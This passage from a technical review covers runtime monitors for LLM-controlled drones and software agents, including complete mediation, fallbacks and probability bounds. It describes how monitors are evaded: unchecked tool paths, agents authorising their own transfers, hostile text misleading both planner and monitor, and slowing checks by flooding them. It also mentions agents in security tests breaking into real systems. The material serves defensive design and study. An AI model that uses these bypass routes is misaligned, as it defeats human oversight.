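Anderson describes a Honeywell computer that failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of the memory. But to read or write data elsewhere, the program called the operating system, which mostly ran without that restriction. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. A drone has a similar weakness if its monitor checks flight instructions but not, for example, the maintenance commands that change the autopilot's settings.

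Break-in attempts can reveal flaws in a system but cannot show that it is secure. Anderson concludes that if a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown, though no known team had failed at the time.

A reference monitor also depends on protections it does not provide, including reliable user identification and secure communications. If an enemy can impersonate the company commander, even a monitor that works perfectly will approve the enemy's orders.

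### Closing every other path

The first requirement is complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The monitor must check every attempt, not just the first, as *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) stresses. Suppose the monitor approves a field as a landing site at 13:00, and medics put up a tent there at 13:10. If the monitor reuses its approval at 13:20, the drone may land on the tent.

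*AgentBouncer* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that write software, reuses its decisions for the rest of a run. It can also extend an approval from one item to everything in the same group, such as all the files in a folder. This saves time and is often reasonable for files, but an approval for a landing site can be out of date within minutes.

Whether a planner can bypass the monitor also depends on where the monitor sits in the system. Many monitors for software agents check tool calls, and *Kairos* (2026) points out that these checks cover only the actions the agent declares. If a planner can write and run programs, a program it declares as saving a log could also send a command to the autopilot. *Kairos* therefore isolates the agent and checks data at the only point where data can enter or leave. On a drone, the equivalent would be to run the planner on a separate computer connected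 only to the monitor.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares several ways to ensure that every action is checked. The weakest relies on programmers to send every tool call through a single checkpoint. Static analysis can find some calls that bypass it, but misses calls built at run time and calls hidden in third-party code. The strongest uses the operating system or network settings to block all other routes, so that a call the programmers forgot to send through the checkpoint fails instead of running unchecked.

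Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that no command to a robot can bypass their safety layer, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from that layer. Engineers still need to show that this assumption holds on a real robot. The paper also reports no bypass in 240,000 logged decisions from simulations, but the logs came from the safety layer, so a command that bypassed it might not appear in them.

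Even under complete mediation, the check can make wrong decisions. In these simulations, the layer stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. If nothing bypassed the check, it must have approved the remaining 3.8 per cent.

Engineers can list the paths and test each one, but the list may be wrong. An early version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with built-in checks on AI agents, claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system passed through a check. That claim was withdrawn after a recount. The new list has 59 paths, of which 43 pass through a check, and six of the other 16 are acknowledged gaps. A list for a drone would have to include its radio, maintenance port and software updates as well as the planner's commands.

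### Correct rules and unchecked tools

Kekatos and colleagues looked for gaps in their own medical-evacuation monitor. Three of the five tools that could place a casualty record on a computer did so without going through the spatial check, which decides where a record may go. An agent could therefore send a record to a forbidden place without triggering any rule.

The rules themselves were not at fault. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their temporal rules through an independent monitoring program, which flagged the same six violations as their own monitor and no others. That agreement did not show whether every tool passed through the checks.

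They found one gap by looking for other ways to produce the same effect, another by changing the order of the steps, and the third when a live agent happened to use it. Because they could not rely on agents exposing gaps by chance, they added an automatic test that tries a forbidden placement with every tool that can place a record and checks that the monitor refuses it. The monitor now refuses the placement with all five tools.

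This test checks only the tools on its list, so it would still pass if a software update added a sixth tool and nobody listed it. A safer design would also refuse calls to any tool that the test does not cover.

The second flaw was that the agent could authorise its own transfers of records. Some transfers need permission in advance, and the agent could use the tools for granting it. The monitor now records who issued each authorisation and ignores any that the agent issued.

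Like the reference monitor, this repair depends on reliable identification. If there are several planners, the rule should name the people who may give permission, because two compromised planners could authorise each other even if neither could authorise itself.

A genuine authorisation can still be a mistake. *Agenra* (2026) is a language for writing such permissions, and its developers proved properties of its core by computer. The core uses up each approval so that an agent cannot reuse it, but does not check whether the reviewer judged correctly. The proofs also do not cover the code that passes calls to the core.

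Random tests exposed a different mistake, which made the medical-evacuation monitor too strict. Two parts of the program looked up the same authorisation under different names, so the monitor refused all 33 generated missions in which an agent had permission to open a channel and then opened it. The handwritten attack on that rule contained no authorisation, so it could not reveal the error. Kekatos and colleagues fixed all these faults and repeated their measurements, but they do not claim to have found every gap.

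Large companies have also failed to close every path out of their test environments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in their security tests had broken into real organisations' systems.

### Rules about meaning

A conventional program can compare positions, times and names exactly, but it has no exact test for the meaning of a sentence or the content of a picture. The word list in the medical-evacuation study misses ammunition listed under other terms in a manifest. Adding more words would cause false alarms, since "rounds" would also flag a doctor's rounds. A language model can usually tell the two meanings of "rounds" apart, and an image model may recognise a red cross on a roof.

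A model with billions of parameters cannot meet Anderson's third requirement because nobody can analyse it completely. If the monitor is such a model, engineers have a measured error rate instead of a guarantee. Hostile text can also mislead such a monitor, just as it can mislead the planner. RoboGuard therefore does not show the operator's request to the model that writes its rules.

Engineers can limit how much a monitor depends on its learned part. In *AgentBouncer*, a fixed profile settles the requests it covers, and a language model judges whether each remaining request is safe and necessary for the task. Kekatos and colleagues designed their text check so that a learned classifier could replace the word list. They would prefer a classifier that has a known error rate and can decline to answer when unsure, but they have not tried one yet.

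*SHIELD* uses a language model on board a physical robot to detect hijacked commands. The model stores the original mission and compares each incoming command with it. If a command does not fit, the robot stops until secure communication returns, or continues with settings chosen in advance. Its developers attacked the robot's communication link and judged the method practical, but their summary gives no detection rate. An attacker on the link cannot change the stored mission, but the model still has to read the attacker's commands, which could include text written to mislead it.

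### A probability model that checks a language model

Some judgements about whether a plan makes sense do not need a second language model. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell et al., 2025) describes a check that works without one, built for drones that search for missing people. When a drone's camera detects a possible clue, such as a pair of broken glasses, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family describes it and judges whether it belongs to the missing person. The model then proposes areas to search and decides whether to send a drone or request human input. The check, called a cognition envelope, assesses only the proposed areas, not the model's reasoning.

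The envelope divides the map into cells and estimates how likely the person is to be in each. It multiplies two numbers: how easily the person could have reached the cell in the time since the last sighting, and how strongly people like them are drawn to features such as paths and shorelines. It then adds up the cells in each search area and compares the proposed area with the alternatives in two ways:

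- its rank among all the areas;
- its probability divided by that of the likeliest area.

The envelope approves the plan if both values are high enough. If they aren't, but at least one passes a lower threshold, it refers the plan to a human. Otherwise it rejects the plan. Rank alone would be misleading. For example, if the most likely area has a probability of 60 per cent and the next one 5 per cent, the second area ranks high, but the ratio of its probability to the first area's is only 0.08.

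The thresholds depend on how uncertain the probability model is. Its uncertainty, H, is 0 when one area has all the probability and 1 when all areas are equally likely:

```
threshold = strict value + H × (loose value − strict value)
```

With made-up strict and loose values of 0.9 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.7 when H is 0.5. The check therefore becomes less strict when it has less information, whereas a boundary monitor widens its margin when its position estimate gets worse. The looser threshold makes sense in a search, where a badly chosen area mainly wastes time, but it would be dangerous for a rule that protects people from the drone.

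Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues ran 360 tests on written scenarios set in five places where real searches had happened. The clue was near the missing person's likely location in some scenarios and far from it in others, which made a plan to search around the clue more suspect.

| Position of the clue | Tests | Approved | Referred to a human | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 240 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
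| Far | 120 | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The envelope reacts to implausible locations, but these figures do not show how many bad plans it approved. The experiment did not include a second part of the envelope, which checks the time and battery power a plan needs.

In a second version of the test, the envelope updated its probabilities to account for the clue before checking the plans, and it approved more plans in both groups. This update makes the check less independent, because the envelope raises the probabilities around a clue that the language model rates as relevant and then uses them to check the plan to search there. If the language model is wrong about the clue, the envelope's probabilities will be wrong too.

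Accidental mistakes of this kind were rare, since the language model rejected all ten irrelevant clues. But one of those clues was an old boot in a search for a three-year-old girl, which is probably easier to reject than a decoy that matched her clothes. An enemy could lure drones searching for a lost pilot by leaving a helmet of the right type, which would both mislead the planner and raise the envelope's probabilities. The experiments included no such attack.

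The planner and the envelope also use the same terrain data, some of which comes from a neural network that labels satellite images. If the data omit a bridge, both may treat the far bank as unreachable. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn that shared data can make the check confirm the planner's mistakes. They recommend testing the envelope as thoroughly as the system it checks, because a fault in its logic could silently approve bad plans or block good ones.

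### Two errors of five per cent

Multiplying the planner's error rate by the monitor's gives the rate of approved harmful plans only if the two kinds of error are independent. Suppose that what a planner reads misleads it in 5 per cent of missions, and that a learned monitor is also misled in 5 per cent. In 10,000 missions, the planner produces 500 harmful plans. The monitor approves 25 of them (0.25 per cent of missions) if the errors are independent, but all 500 (5 per cent) if the same inputs mislead both.

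Between these two cases, the result depends on the correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If p is the planner's error rate and q the monitor's, the share of missions in which both fail is

```
p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))
```

| Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between the planner's and the monitor's errors makes them fail together almost five times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Testers cannot determine this correlation from the monitor's average error rate, so they have to test the monitor on the inputs that misled the planner.

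Repeating a check helps less when the same fault can affect every look. Qin and colleagues calculate that a detector which catches a share s of violations at each look will catch 1 − (1 − s)^k of them in k looks. At 60 per cent a look, it would catch 99 per cent after five looks. The formula assumes that the looks are independent, but mud on a camera lens would spoil all five. In their simulation, the detectors found 61.3 per cent of violations, barely more than the 60 per cent expected from a single look.

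The risk is higher when an opponent searches for inputs that mislead both models. Even if only 0.25 per cent of hostile texts do so, an opponent who tries 1,000 of them in private can expect to find two or three.

### How far different checks reduce the overlap

The usual reply is to give the monitor different inputs, build it on a different model, or use a different method altogether. The evidence is strongest for different inputs. In the sorting tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, a second check by the same model stopped most attacks, so even two copies of one model do not always fail together. But only removing the text from the picture stopped every attack on all three models. A monitor that has to read a manifest could not use this defense.

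Using a different model as the monitor helps less than average error rates suggest. Of the three models in those tests, even the one that best resisted hostile notes on average often followed the most effective note, which is the one an enemy would use. The models were tested as planners, so the figures for a monitor could differ.

There is some evidence that combining checks that use different methods makes a monitor harder to mislead. When Kekatos and colleagues forged an authorisation, it passed the temporal check, but the spatial check still blocked the forbidden transfer. They had not planned for this benefit and do not claim that it extends to other kinds of forged evidence.

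In the main results from Kekatos and colleagues, each of the three checks alone missed 78 per cent of the nine attacks. If the misses had been independent, two checks together would have missed about 60 per cent and all three about 47 per cent. Every pair missed fewer than that, and all three together missed at most one attack. The misses overlapped less than chance would predict because the checks test different facts. However, nine attacks is a small sample, and Kekatos and colleagues designed them to exercise particular checks. Part of the improvement also comes from the labels that the text check supplies to the other two.

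No comparable figures exist for the cognition envelope. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues expect a language model that checks itself to repeat its own mistakes, but they did not compare self-checking with the envelope.

Different methods can also share a source of error. All three checks in the medical-evacuation study read the same record of events. The program that writes this record is separate from the planner, so a compromised planner cannot falsify it, but a fault in that program could mislead all three checks at once.

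## Whether a safe fallback exists

Even a monitor with perfect information can only refuse an action. A fallback must then control the vehicle, and the fifth condition of the guarantee is that this fallback is available in time and works from every state in the recoverable set. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) relies heavily on this condition in its proof. Its controller switches to a stop when too little time remains before a possible violation. The paper's guarantee assumes that the switch is instant, and engineers must prove beforehand that the stop works wherever the switch might happen.

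Engineers can often provide that proof on a factory floor, where a stopped robot rarely hurts anyone, but it may be impossible over a battlefield. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres a second, 60 metres above ground that the enemy defends with guns. It is 9 kilometres from its launch site and has 12 minutes of battery left. The enemy is jamming its radio link and began jamming satellite positioning a minute ago. The drone now estimates its position from its own motion, with an error that may already be 30 metres and grows by half a metre a second. The monitor then rejects the planner's proposed action.

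### Five fallbacks over defended ground

Stopping is a safe fallback for many ground robots, but a drone that stops its motors falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 60 metres hits the ground after about 3.5 seconds, about 50 metres ahead, at more than 30 metres a second.

A hovering drone stays in the air, where it is an easy target. It also drifts, because the software holds the estimated position still while the true position moves at up to half a metre a second. The drone's battery limits how long it can hover.

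Landing stops the drone from drifting, but the enemy may capture it and the model on board. Landing may also injure someone, because a drone whose position is uncertain by 30 metres cannot use a map to determine whether it is above a field or a street. A downward-facing camera would help if it works in the available light.

Returning home takes ten minutes, which leaves two minutes of battery. Suppose the route passes 150 metres from a village at the halfway point. By then the position error could be 180 metres, so the drone could fly over the houses while its estimated position stays on the route. Its heading may also show the enemy where the base is. If the enemy sends a false satellite signal instead of jamming, the drone may fly to a place the enemy has chosen instead of returning home.

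Asking a human is often the best fallback when the link works. Here the request cannot get through, so the drone needs another fallback while it waits. Even if the link works intermittently, the request may reveal the drone's position, and the reply may be out of date when it arrives.

| Fallback | Vehicle | Mission | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the motors | Probably destroyed | Fails | At risk below and ahead |
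| Hover | Exposed to fire | Pauses | At risk if it drifts or falls |
| Land | May be captured | Fails | At risk at the landing site |
| Return home | Must pass the guns again | Ends early | At risk if it strays over the village |
| Ask a human | Depends on what it does while waiting | Pauses | Depends on what it does while waiting |

None of the fallbacks in the table protects the vehicle, the mission and bystanders at once, so choosing one means choosing which harm to accept. The best choice also changes along the route. Landing in an empty wood may harm nobody, but over a village, flying for another 30 seconds may be the least dangerous action.

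A rule against harming bystanders and a rule against letting the enemy capture the drone have different recoverable sets. If the drone's state is in only one of these sets, no fallback can guarantee both rules. As with the response to an "unknown" verdict, a commander has to decide before the mission which rule to give up, and the guarantee then covers only the remaining rules.

### How fallbacks have performed under attack

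Some fallbacks work under attack. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), researchers flooded a quadcopter's flight computer with data in mid-air, and the drone began flying in widening circles. A monitor detected the abnormal tilt, cut off the untrusted controller and switched to a simple safety controller, which steadied the drone. The monitor also switched controllers when an attacker shut down the untrusted one. Both attacks hit software that the safety controller did not need.

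Attacks on sensors are harder to survive, because the fallback may depend on the same sensors. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) emulated a drone whose controller received bad sensor data. When the data were old, the software took longer to detect the attack, but the drone could then land safely. When fixed default values replaced the data, the software detected the attack quickly, but the drone crashed. Random values triggered the failsafe in 27 per cent of runs, and the drone crashed in all of those. An alarm therefore does not show that the system will recover. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) found a similar gap in a software agent working with corrupted evidence. Its monitor detected instability in 79 per cent of episodes, but the agent recovered in only 3 per cent of those.

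A fallback can also be missing or broken. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) reports that the Crazyflie, a very small drone, had no safe mode and crashed when researchers jammed it in autonomous flight. When jammed under manual control, it held its last command and stayed in the air. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019), a survey of a common drone communication protocol, describes a simulated flooding attack in which the drone crashed because of an error in its failsafe mode. Engineers have few chances to find such faults in normal flight because failsafe code seldom runs then.

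### Provoking the fallback on purpose

An opponent who knows what triggers the fallback can use it against the system. Behzadan (2017) pointed out in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* that if a drone hovers whenever it loses its link, jamming the link holds it in place and makes it easier to shoot down or capture. Some military drones destroy themselves when they detect capture, so an opponent who can imitate the signs of capture can make them do so.

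An opponent can exploit a fallback with very little jamming. Suppose a drone hovers for a minute after losing its link for five seconds. One five-second burst of jamming each minute would keep it hovering until a 20-minute battery ran out, with only 100 seconds of jamming in total. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, lists a forced landing among the results of denial-of-service attacks, along with crashing and drifting.

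Fallbacks can also conflict when several vehicles use them at once. Behzadan describes four aircraft in two pairs, each pair on a collision course at a different altitude. The avoidance system tells one aircraft in the upper pair to descend and one in the lower pair to climb, which puts those two on a new collision course with too little time to correct it. An opponent who can falsify traffic data could arrange this.

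Researchers on self-driving cars have studied attacks of this kind under the name "semantic denial of service". In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), the attacker aims to make the planning software so cautious that the car never reaches its destination. The researchers chose this goal because they expected makers to design their cars to be as conservative as possible. The paper cites a Waymo car that got stuck in the middle of a road without any attack, forcing other drivers into the opposite lane. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that emergency braking and similar systems use simple rules because engineers value predictability. Such rules are easier to verify, but they are also easier for an opponent to predict.

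In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) formalizes this problem for mobile phone networks instead of drones. As with false position readings, an attacker who controls enough measurements can make a safe state and an unsafe one look the same. The monitor may then miss a real danger or interrupt a system that is working properly.

Al-Eryani simulated several monitors against one such attack, on a scale where a load of 1 marks the safety limit:

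| Monitor | Fallback starts | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts an estimate that the attacker can choose | Never | 52.9 |
| Stops when the readings are ambiguous | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Stops when any state that fits the readings is too close to the limit | Step 13 | 0.58 |

The monitor in the last row kept the system safe and let it run eight steps longer than the monitor that stopped it at the first ambiguity. Even with this monitor, an attacker can push the system towards the limit and, as Al-Eryani notes, start the fallback at will.

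More trustworthy sensors reduce the problem but do not remove it. In Al-Eryani's example, the monitor could tolerate false data on all six of the other channels once the state depended only on three counters that handsets could not influence. But an opponent can also create a real danger, for example by flying a cheap drone across the route. The monitor then has accurate data and is right to intervene, but the opponent has still stopped the mission.

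The better defence is to make the fallback less useful to the opponent. A drone that loses its link could continue along a route that a commander approved before launch, as long as its position estimate is accurate enough. It could also move to cover before it hovers, or resume the mission as soon as the danger passes. Each option adds states from which engineers must prove that the fallback works.

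### The price of a slow check

The fallback must still work when the monitor finishes its check, and one that works at the start of the check may not. The drone approaching a forbidden area at 15 metres a second needs a margin of 28.5 metres if it starts to brake after 0.4 seconds. If the check takes 2 seconds, the drone covers 30 metres instead of 6 before it brakes, and the margin grows to 52.5 metres.

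That figure assumes a steady speed during the check. If the untrusted software can accelerate the drone at 5 metres per second squared for those 2 seconds, the drone travels 40 metres, reaches 25 metres per second and needs another 62.5 metres to stop. The margin is then 102.5 metres, which could close off many of the gaps between forbidden areas. To keep the original 28.5-metre margin with a 2-second check, even at a steady speed, the drone would have to slow to 9.6 metres per second. That would give the enemy more time to shoot at it.

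The drone could instead brake while it waits for the answer. If its first reaction still took 0.4 seconds, the margin would stay at 28.5 metres however long the full check lasted. Two seconds of braking would slow the drone to 5 metres a second, and regaining its speed would take two more. Each false alarm would therefore put it about 1.3 seconds behind schedule. An opponent could delay the drone further by causing many false alarms, but the drone would not cross the boundary.

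Designers also have to decide what happens when a check runs past its time limit. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for supervising AI systems, then blocks high-risk actions but may let lower-risk ones through and log them for later review. After repeated overruns, it moves the whole system into a restricted mode. Letting lower-risk actions through keeps a slow check from halting everything, but an opponent who can slow the check, for example by flooding it with text, can get some of those actions through unchecked.

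### AESOP: keeping several fallbacks within reach

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) turns the idea of slowing down while thinking into a complete system called AESOP. A language model chooses the fallback, but the drone can start reacting before the model has finished.

The fast part looks for anything unusual. Before the flight, engineers collect descriptions of normal scenes and use a small language model to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In flight, an object detector describes the camera image, the model embeds that description, and the software compares the result with the stored embeddings. In the simplest version, the anomaly score depends on the closest match. Engineers set the threshold so that, for example, 95 per cent of the normal scenes score below it. Detecting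 objects and computing the embedding took about a twentieth of a second on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone.

An unusual scene is not necessarily dangerous, so an alarm triggers a slower check by a larger language model. The model reads a description of the scene and a list of available fallbacks, such as landing in a particular field. It reasons step by step, then either lets the flight continue or picks a fallback from the list.

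Meanwhile, a conventional controller keeps the fallbacks reachable. Several times a second it calculates a path towards the goal and a path to each of several safe regions. Two constraints tie these paths together:

- The path to the goal and the fallback paths begin with the same command, so taking the next step towards the goal never uses up the last way out.
- The fallback paths share all their commands for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the slow model may take.

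After an alarm, the drone follows the part that all the fallback paths share, so every region on the model's list is still within reach when the model responds. The drone usually slows down or descends along this shared part.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if suitable paths exist at the start, the drone always stays within its physical and safety limits, always has at least one reachable fallback, and reaches the region the language model picks within a fixed time of the alarm. The proof assumes that the drone moves exactly as its mathematical model predicts, that the chosen regions are safe, and that the language model's answer arrives within K steps.

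They compared three controllers in 500 simulated scenarios, allowing 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. A controller that planned a fallback only after the answer arrived reached the region the model chose 15 per cent of the time. One that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay did so 23 per cent of the time, and AESOP did so 100 per cent of the time. The simulated drone flew at no more than 1.5 metres a second along each axis, a tenth of the braking drone's speed. The score also measures only whether the drone reached the region, not whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 recognised 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and raised a false alarm on 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

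In one test, AESOP had to land a real quadcopter on a red box. When another drone was on the box, AESOP diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the fast detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. These demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

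Delay is the main weakness on a battlefield. The quadcopter queried a model in the cloud, and the average response time measured from its computer was 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 for GPT-4, both well above the 1.5 seconds in the simulation. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 283 metres while it waited for GPT-4. Models newer than these 2024 ones may answer faster, but no cloud model can answer over a jammed link, so K has no upper limit and the proof no longer applies. The planner's successor would have to run on board, or the controller would need a default fallback for when time runs out. Sinha and colleagues leave the default to future work.

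An opponent could also exploit both language models. Strange objects on the ground would repeatedly set off the fast detector and slow the drone. Hostile text in view of the camera might then influence which fallback the slow model picks. Because the model can choose only from a fixed list, the harm is limited to the worst region on that list, so engineers have a good reason to keep the list short.

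Fixed regions are less useful when the ground changes. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that uses a model to look for possible fallback sites during normal flight. When a monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS quickly plans a route to one of these sites that avoids dangers such as a burning building. It can find a safe roof that nobody marked on a map. But in experiments by Burbano and colleagues, a false sign made a drone choose a roof covered in debris, so a model's choice of fallback site needs its own protection against hostile text.

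### What refusals cost in the evacuation study

Reaching a fallback safely does not complete the mission. In their medical-evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues measured how often a mission still succeeded after the monitor had refused an action. They simulated 400 episodes in which a conventional program acted as the planner. The program looked for the fastest evacuation for an urgent casualty and did not include the rules for releasing casualty records.

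| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Episodes in which the record was delivered | 100% | 85% |

The 77 per cent figure depends on the mix of scenarios and on a planner built to ignore the rules, so it does not predict how often a real planner would break them. Comparing the two sets of runs is still informative because only the monitor differed between them.

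The monitor refused at least one call in 308 episodes. In 80.5 per cent of these, the planner still delivered the record lawfully, usually after two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. It could do this because each refusal included a reason. If the destination was wrong, the planner tried the next facility, and if an authorisation was missing, it requested one and tried again. Requesting authorisation requires a working link, so jamming would probably turn some of these recoveries into failures.

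The other 60 episodes ended without a delivery because, according to Kekatos and colleagues, no permitted facility was reachable. They do not explain the other 19 of the 79 episodes that had no permitted route. Some records contained no casualty details, so the release rules probably did not apply to them.

They also tested a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, in 12 episodes under each of four conditions. Without a monitor, it reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes when given a planted instruction and in 1 of 12 without one. With the monitor, it never reached that state, whether or not the instruction was planted. These samples are small, and zero violations in 12 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24 per cent.

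The monitor refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode with the planted instruction and 4.6 without it, so most refusals occurred in missions that would have broken no rule. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found unnecessary interventions in simulated drives without faults. At the paper's recommended look-ahead distance, its monitor triggered an average of 1.5 fallbacks per drive, and 83 per cent of the missions succeeded. The published averages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests very few drives per setting.

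### When a failed mission is the right result

Kekatos and colleagues argue that when no permitted route exists, a correct monitor must let the mission fail. They consider the lost deliveries a consequence of the guarantee, not a defect, because military obligations are binding and can't be weighed against usefulness like preferences. Relaxing the rules for urgent missions would also weaken security, because an opponent would plant text to make the mission seem urgent.

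*Too Afraid to Drive* instead treats a failed mission as the result of a software vulnerability. The two positions are compatible when the facts are clear. A car that stops for a harmless object could have continued safely, so stopping gained nothing. In the 60 failed evacuation episodes, any delivery would have broken a rule. Researchers can tell these cases apart in a simulation, but a drone with a jammed link often cannot, so its refusal may be a correct decision or the result of a successful attack.

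The harder disagreement is about cases where no permitted route exists but the rule matters less than the mission. Because the evacuation monitor has no rule that a casualty must reach a surgeon, the study counts a wrongly released record as a safety failure but an abandoned evacuation only as a lost delivery. A surgeon might reasonably prefer an improperly shared record to none. Commanders who share that view may switch the monitor off, a risk that also shaped the design of Auto GCAS.

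Few people would accept an exception to a rule such as "do not strike the hospital" to save a mission. For a rule about medical records, a commander could authorise a narrow exception before launch, such as letting one named hospital receive the record of any casualty whose life is in danger. The monitor could check that exception without a communications link, and the planner could not create it. But somebody still has to establish that the casualty's life is in danger, and if the evidence is a text report, an opponent can forge it.

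## What tests and probability bounds can show

The guarantee of runtime assurance applies only when all five conditions hold, and engineers can seldom be certain that they do. If each condition fails in at most 1 per cent of missions, all five hold in at least 95 per cent of missions, whether or not the failures tend to coincide. Confidence in the 95 per cent figure depends on how strong the evidence is for the 1 per cent figure.

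### Three checks at three moments

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can certify everything a safe mission needs. They divide safety into three parts: whether the plan matches the order and the policy, whether the system is approved to act in its present surroundings, and whether the vehicle moves safely. Their argument has three premises:

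1. A check of the plan against the order and the policy must come before the vehicle acts, because nobody can reliably undo a physical action.
2. Whether the surroundings are acceptable depends on the actual state of the world, which the system learns only from its sensors. An earlier check would have to assume that state or forbid almost everything.
3. Whether the motion is safe depends on the path the vehicle really follows, and that path does not exist until the vehicle moves.

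For the drone near the village, a check before launch can confirm that the commander ordered the search and that the plan avoids the houses, but not that the wind over the tree line will be within limits an hour later or that the drone will brake in time. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either leaves one part uncertified or combines three stages in one component.

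The second half of that conclusion makes the argument hard to refute, since any single monitor that did all three jobs would count as three hidden stages. The objection to hidden stages is practical, because an assessor cannot measure the failure rate of a stage without a visible boundary. The argument is therefore stronger as a case for making a monitor easy to inspect than as a proof that fewer layers cannot work.

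The moments also overlap more than the premises suggest. A drone can use its sensors before take-off, so one check could cover both the order and the surroundings, although it would need repeating in flight. Some policy questions come up only during the mission. For example, RoboGuard could not write its rule against moving towards a person until the robot had found that person.

### Contracts and the chain rule

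Bensalem and colleagues connect the layers with assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what a component may rely on and what it must guarantee in return. In the probabilistic version, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave resting residents alone.

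| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | An authorised person made the request | The plan follows the request and breaks no policy | Rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Surroundings | The order layer kept its promise | The robot acts only in approved conditions | Blocks Room 15 during a clinical procedure and limits speed in a dim corridor |
| Motion | Conditions are approved and the speed limit applies | No collision and no excessive force | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

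The contracts let engineers verify each layer by a different method, such as logic for policies and a barrier function for motion. The chain rule of probability then combines the results:

```
P(all three hold) = P(order) × P(surroundings | order)
                    × P(motion | order and surroundings)
```

The vertical bar means "given". For example, the middle factor is the share of missions in which the surroundings layer meets its guarantee, counting only missions in which the order layer met its own.

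If each factor is 99 per cent, all three layers hold in 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent, of missions. Over 100 independent missions, the chance that no layer fails is about 5 per cent. If failures cluster, for example because one storm affects many flights, that chance is higher, but when failures do occur, many occur together. For a 95 per cent chance that no layer fails in 100 independent missions, each layer could fail only about once in 5,850 missions.

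The chain rule does not require the layers to fail independently, but it does require their conditional success rates. Engineers who know only each layer's overall failure rate can add those rates up instead. Three layers that each fail 1 per cent of the time all hold in at least 97 per cent of missions, so this cruder method loses almost nothing here, but it loses more when the layers are weaker. With illustrative success rates of 95, 90 and 92 per cent, Bensalem and colleagues can guarantee only 77 per cent by adding up failure rates. With conditional rates of 95, 94 and 96 per cent, the chain rule gives 85.7 per cent. They chose the higher conditional rates because they assumed that the order layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, which engineers would have to confirm in a real deployment.

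Another formula in the paper is unsafe to use because it gives an upper bound, which the paper presents as a lower bound. The formula adds the overlaps between pairs of failures to the cruder result. In the paper's example, it gives 83.0 per cent, but the exact value is 82.6 per cent.

Each of the three layers guards against a different harm, so one cannot make up for another's failure. If the surroundings layer holds in only 75 per cent of missions, the whole system can hold in at most 75 per cent.

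### Objections and open problems

Some developers would rather train safe behaviour into the model. Bensalem and colleagues consider training a useful complement but doubt that it can replace certification. They accept that when engineers can get a yes-or-no proof, it is better than a probability, but argue that a whole system can have only a probability because language models produce varying output and sensors are imperfect. This fits runtime assurance well enough, since the induction proof covers the motion layer and the probability describes how often the proof's conditions hold.

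They also concede that running three checks in sequence takes time, so the design suits planning but not fast control. They acknowledge that the contracts, like the induction proof, do not cover whether the mission succeeds.

Estimating the probabilities is the larger difficulty. The steps of a mission depend on one another, so testers cannot count them as independent trials. Uncertainty in each layer's estimate carries over into the product. If one language model serves several layers, a single weakness may affect them all. A group of vehicles would need a further layer to trace each instruction passed between planners back to a person. Bensalem and colleagues would also like contracts that weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong, but nobody yet has a good measure of how much two plans differ in meaning. They describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates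 ready for use.

### What a run without failures proves

If a system has an independent probability p of failing on each mission, the chance of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5 per cent and the system completes all n missions without failing, testers can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence.

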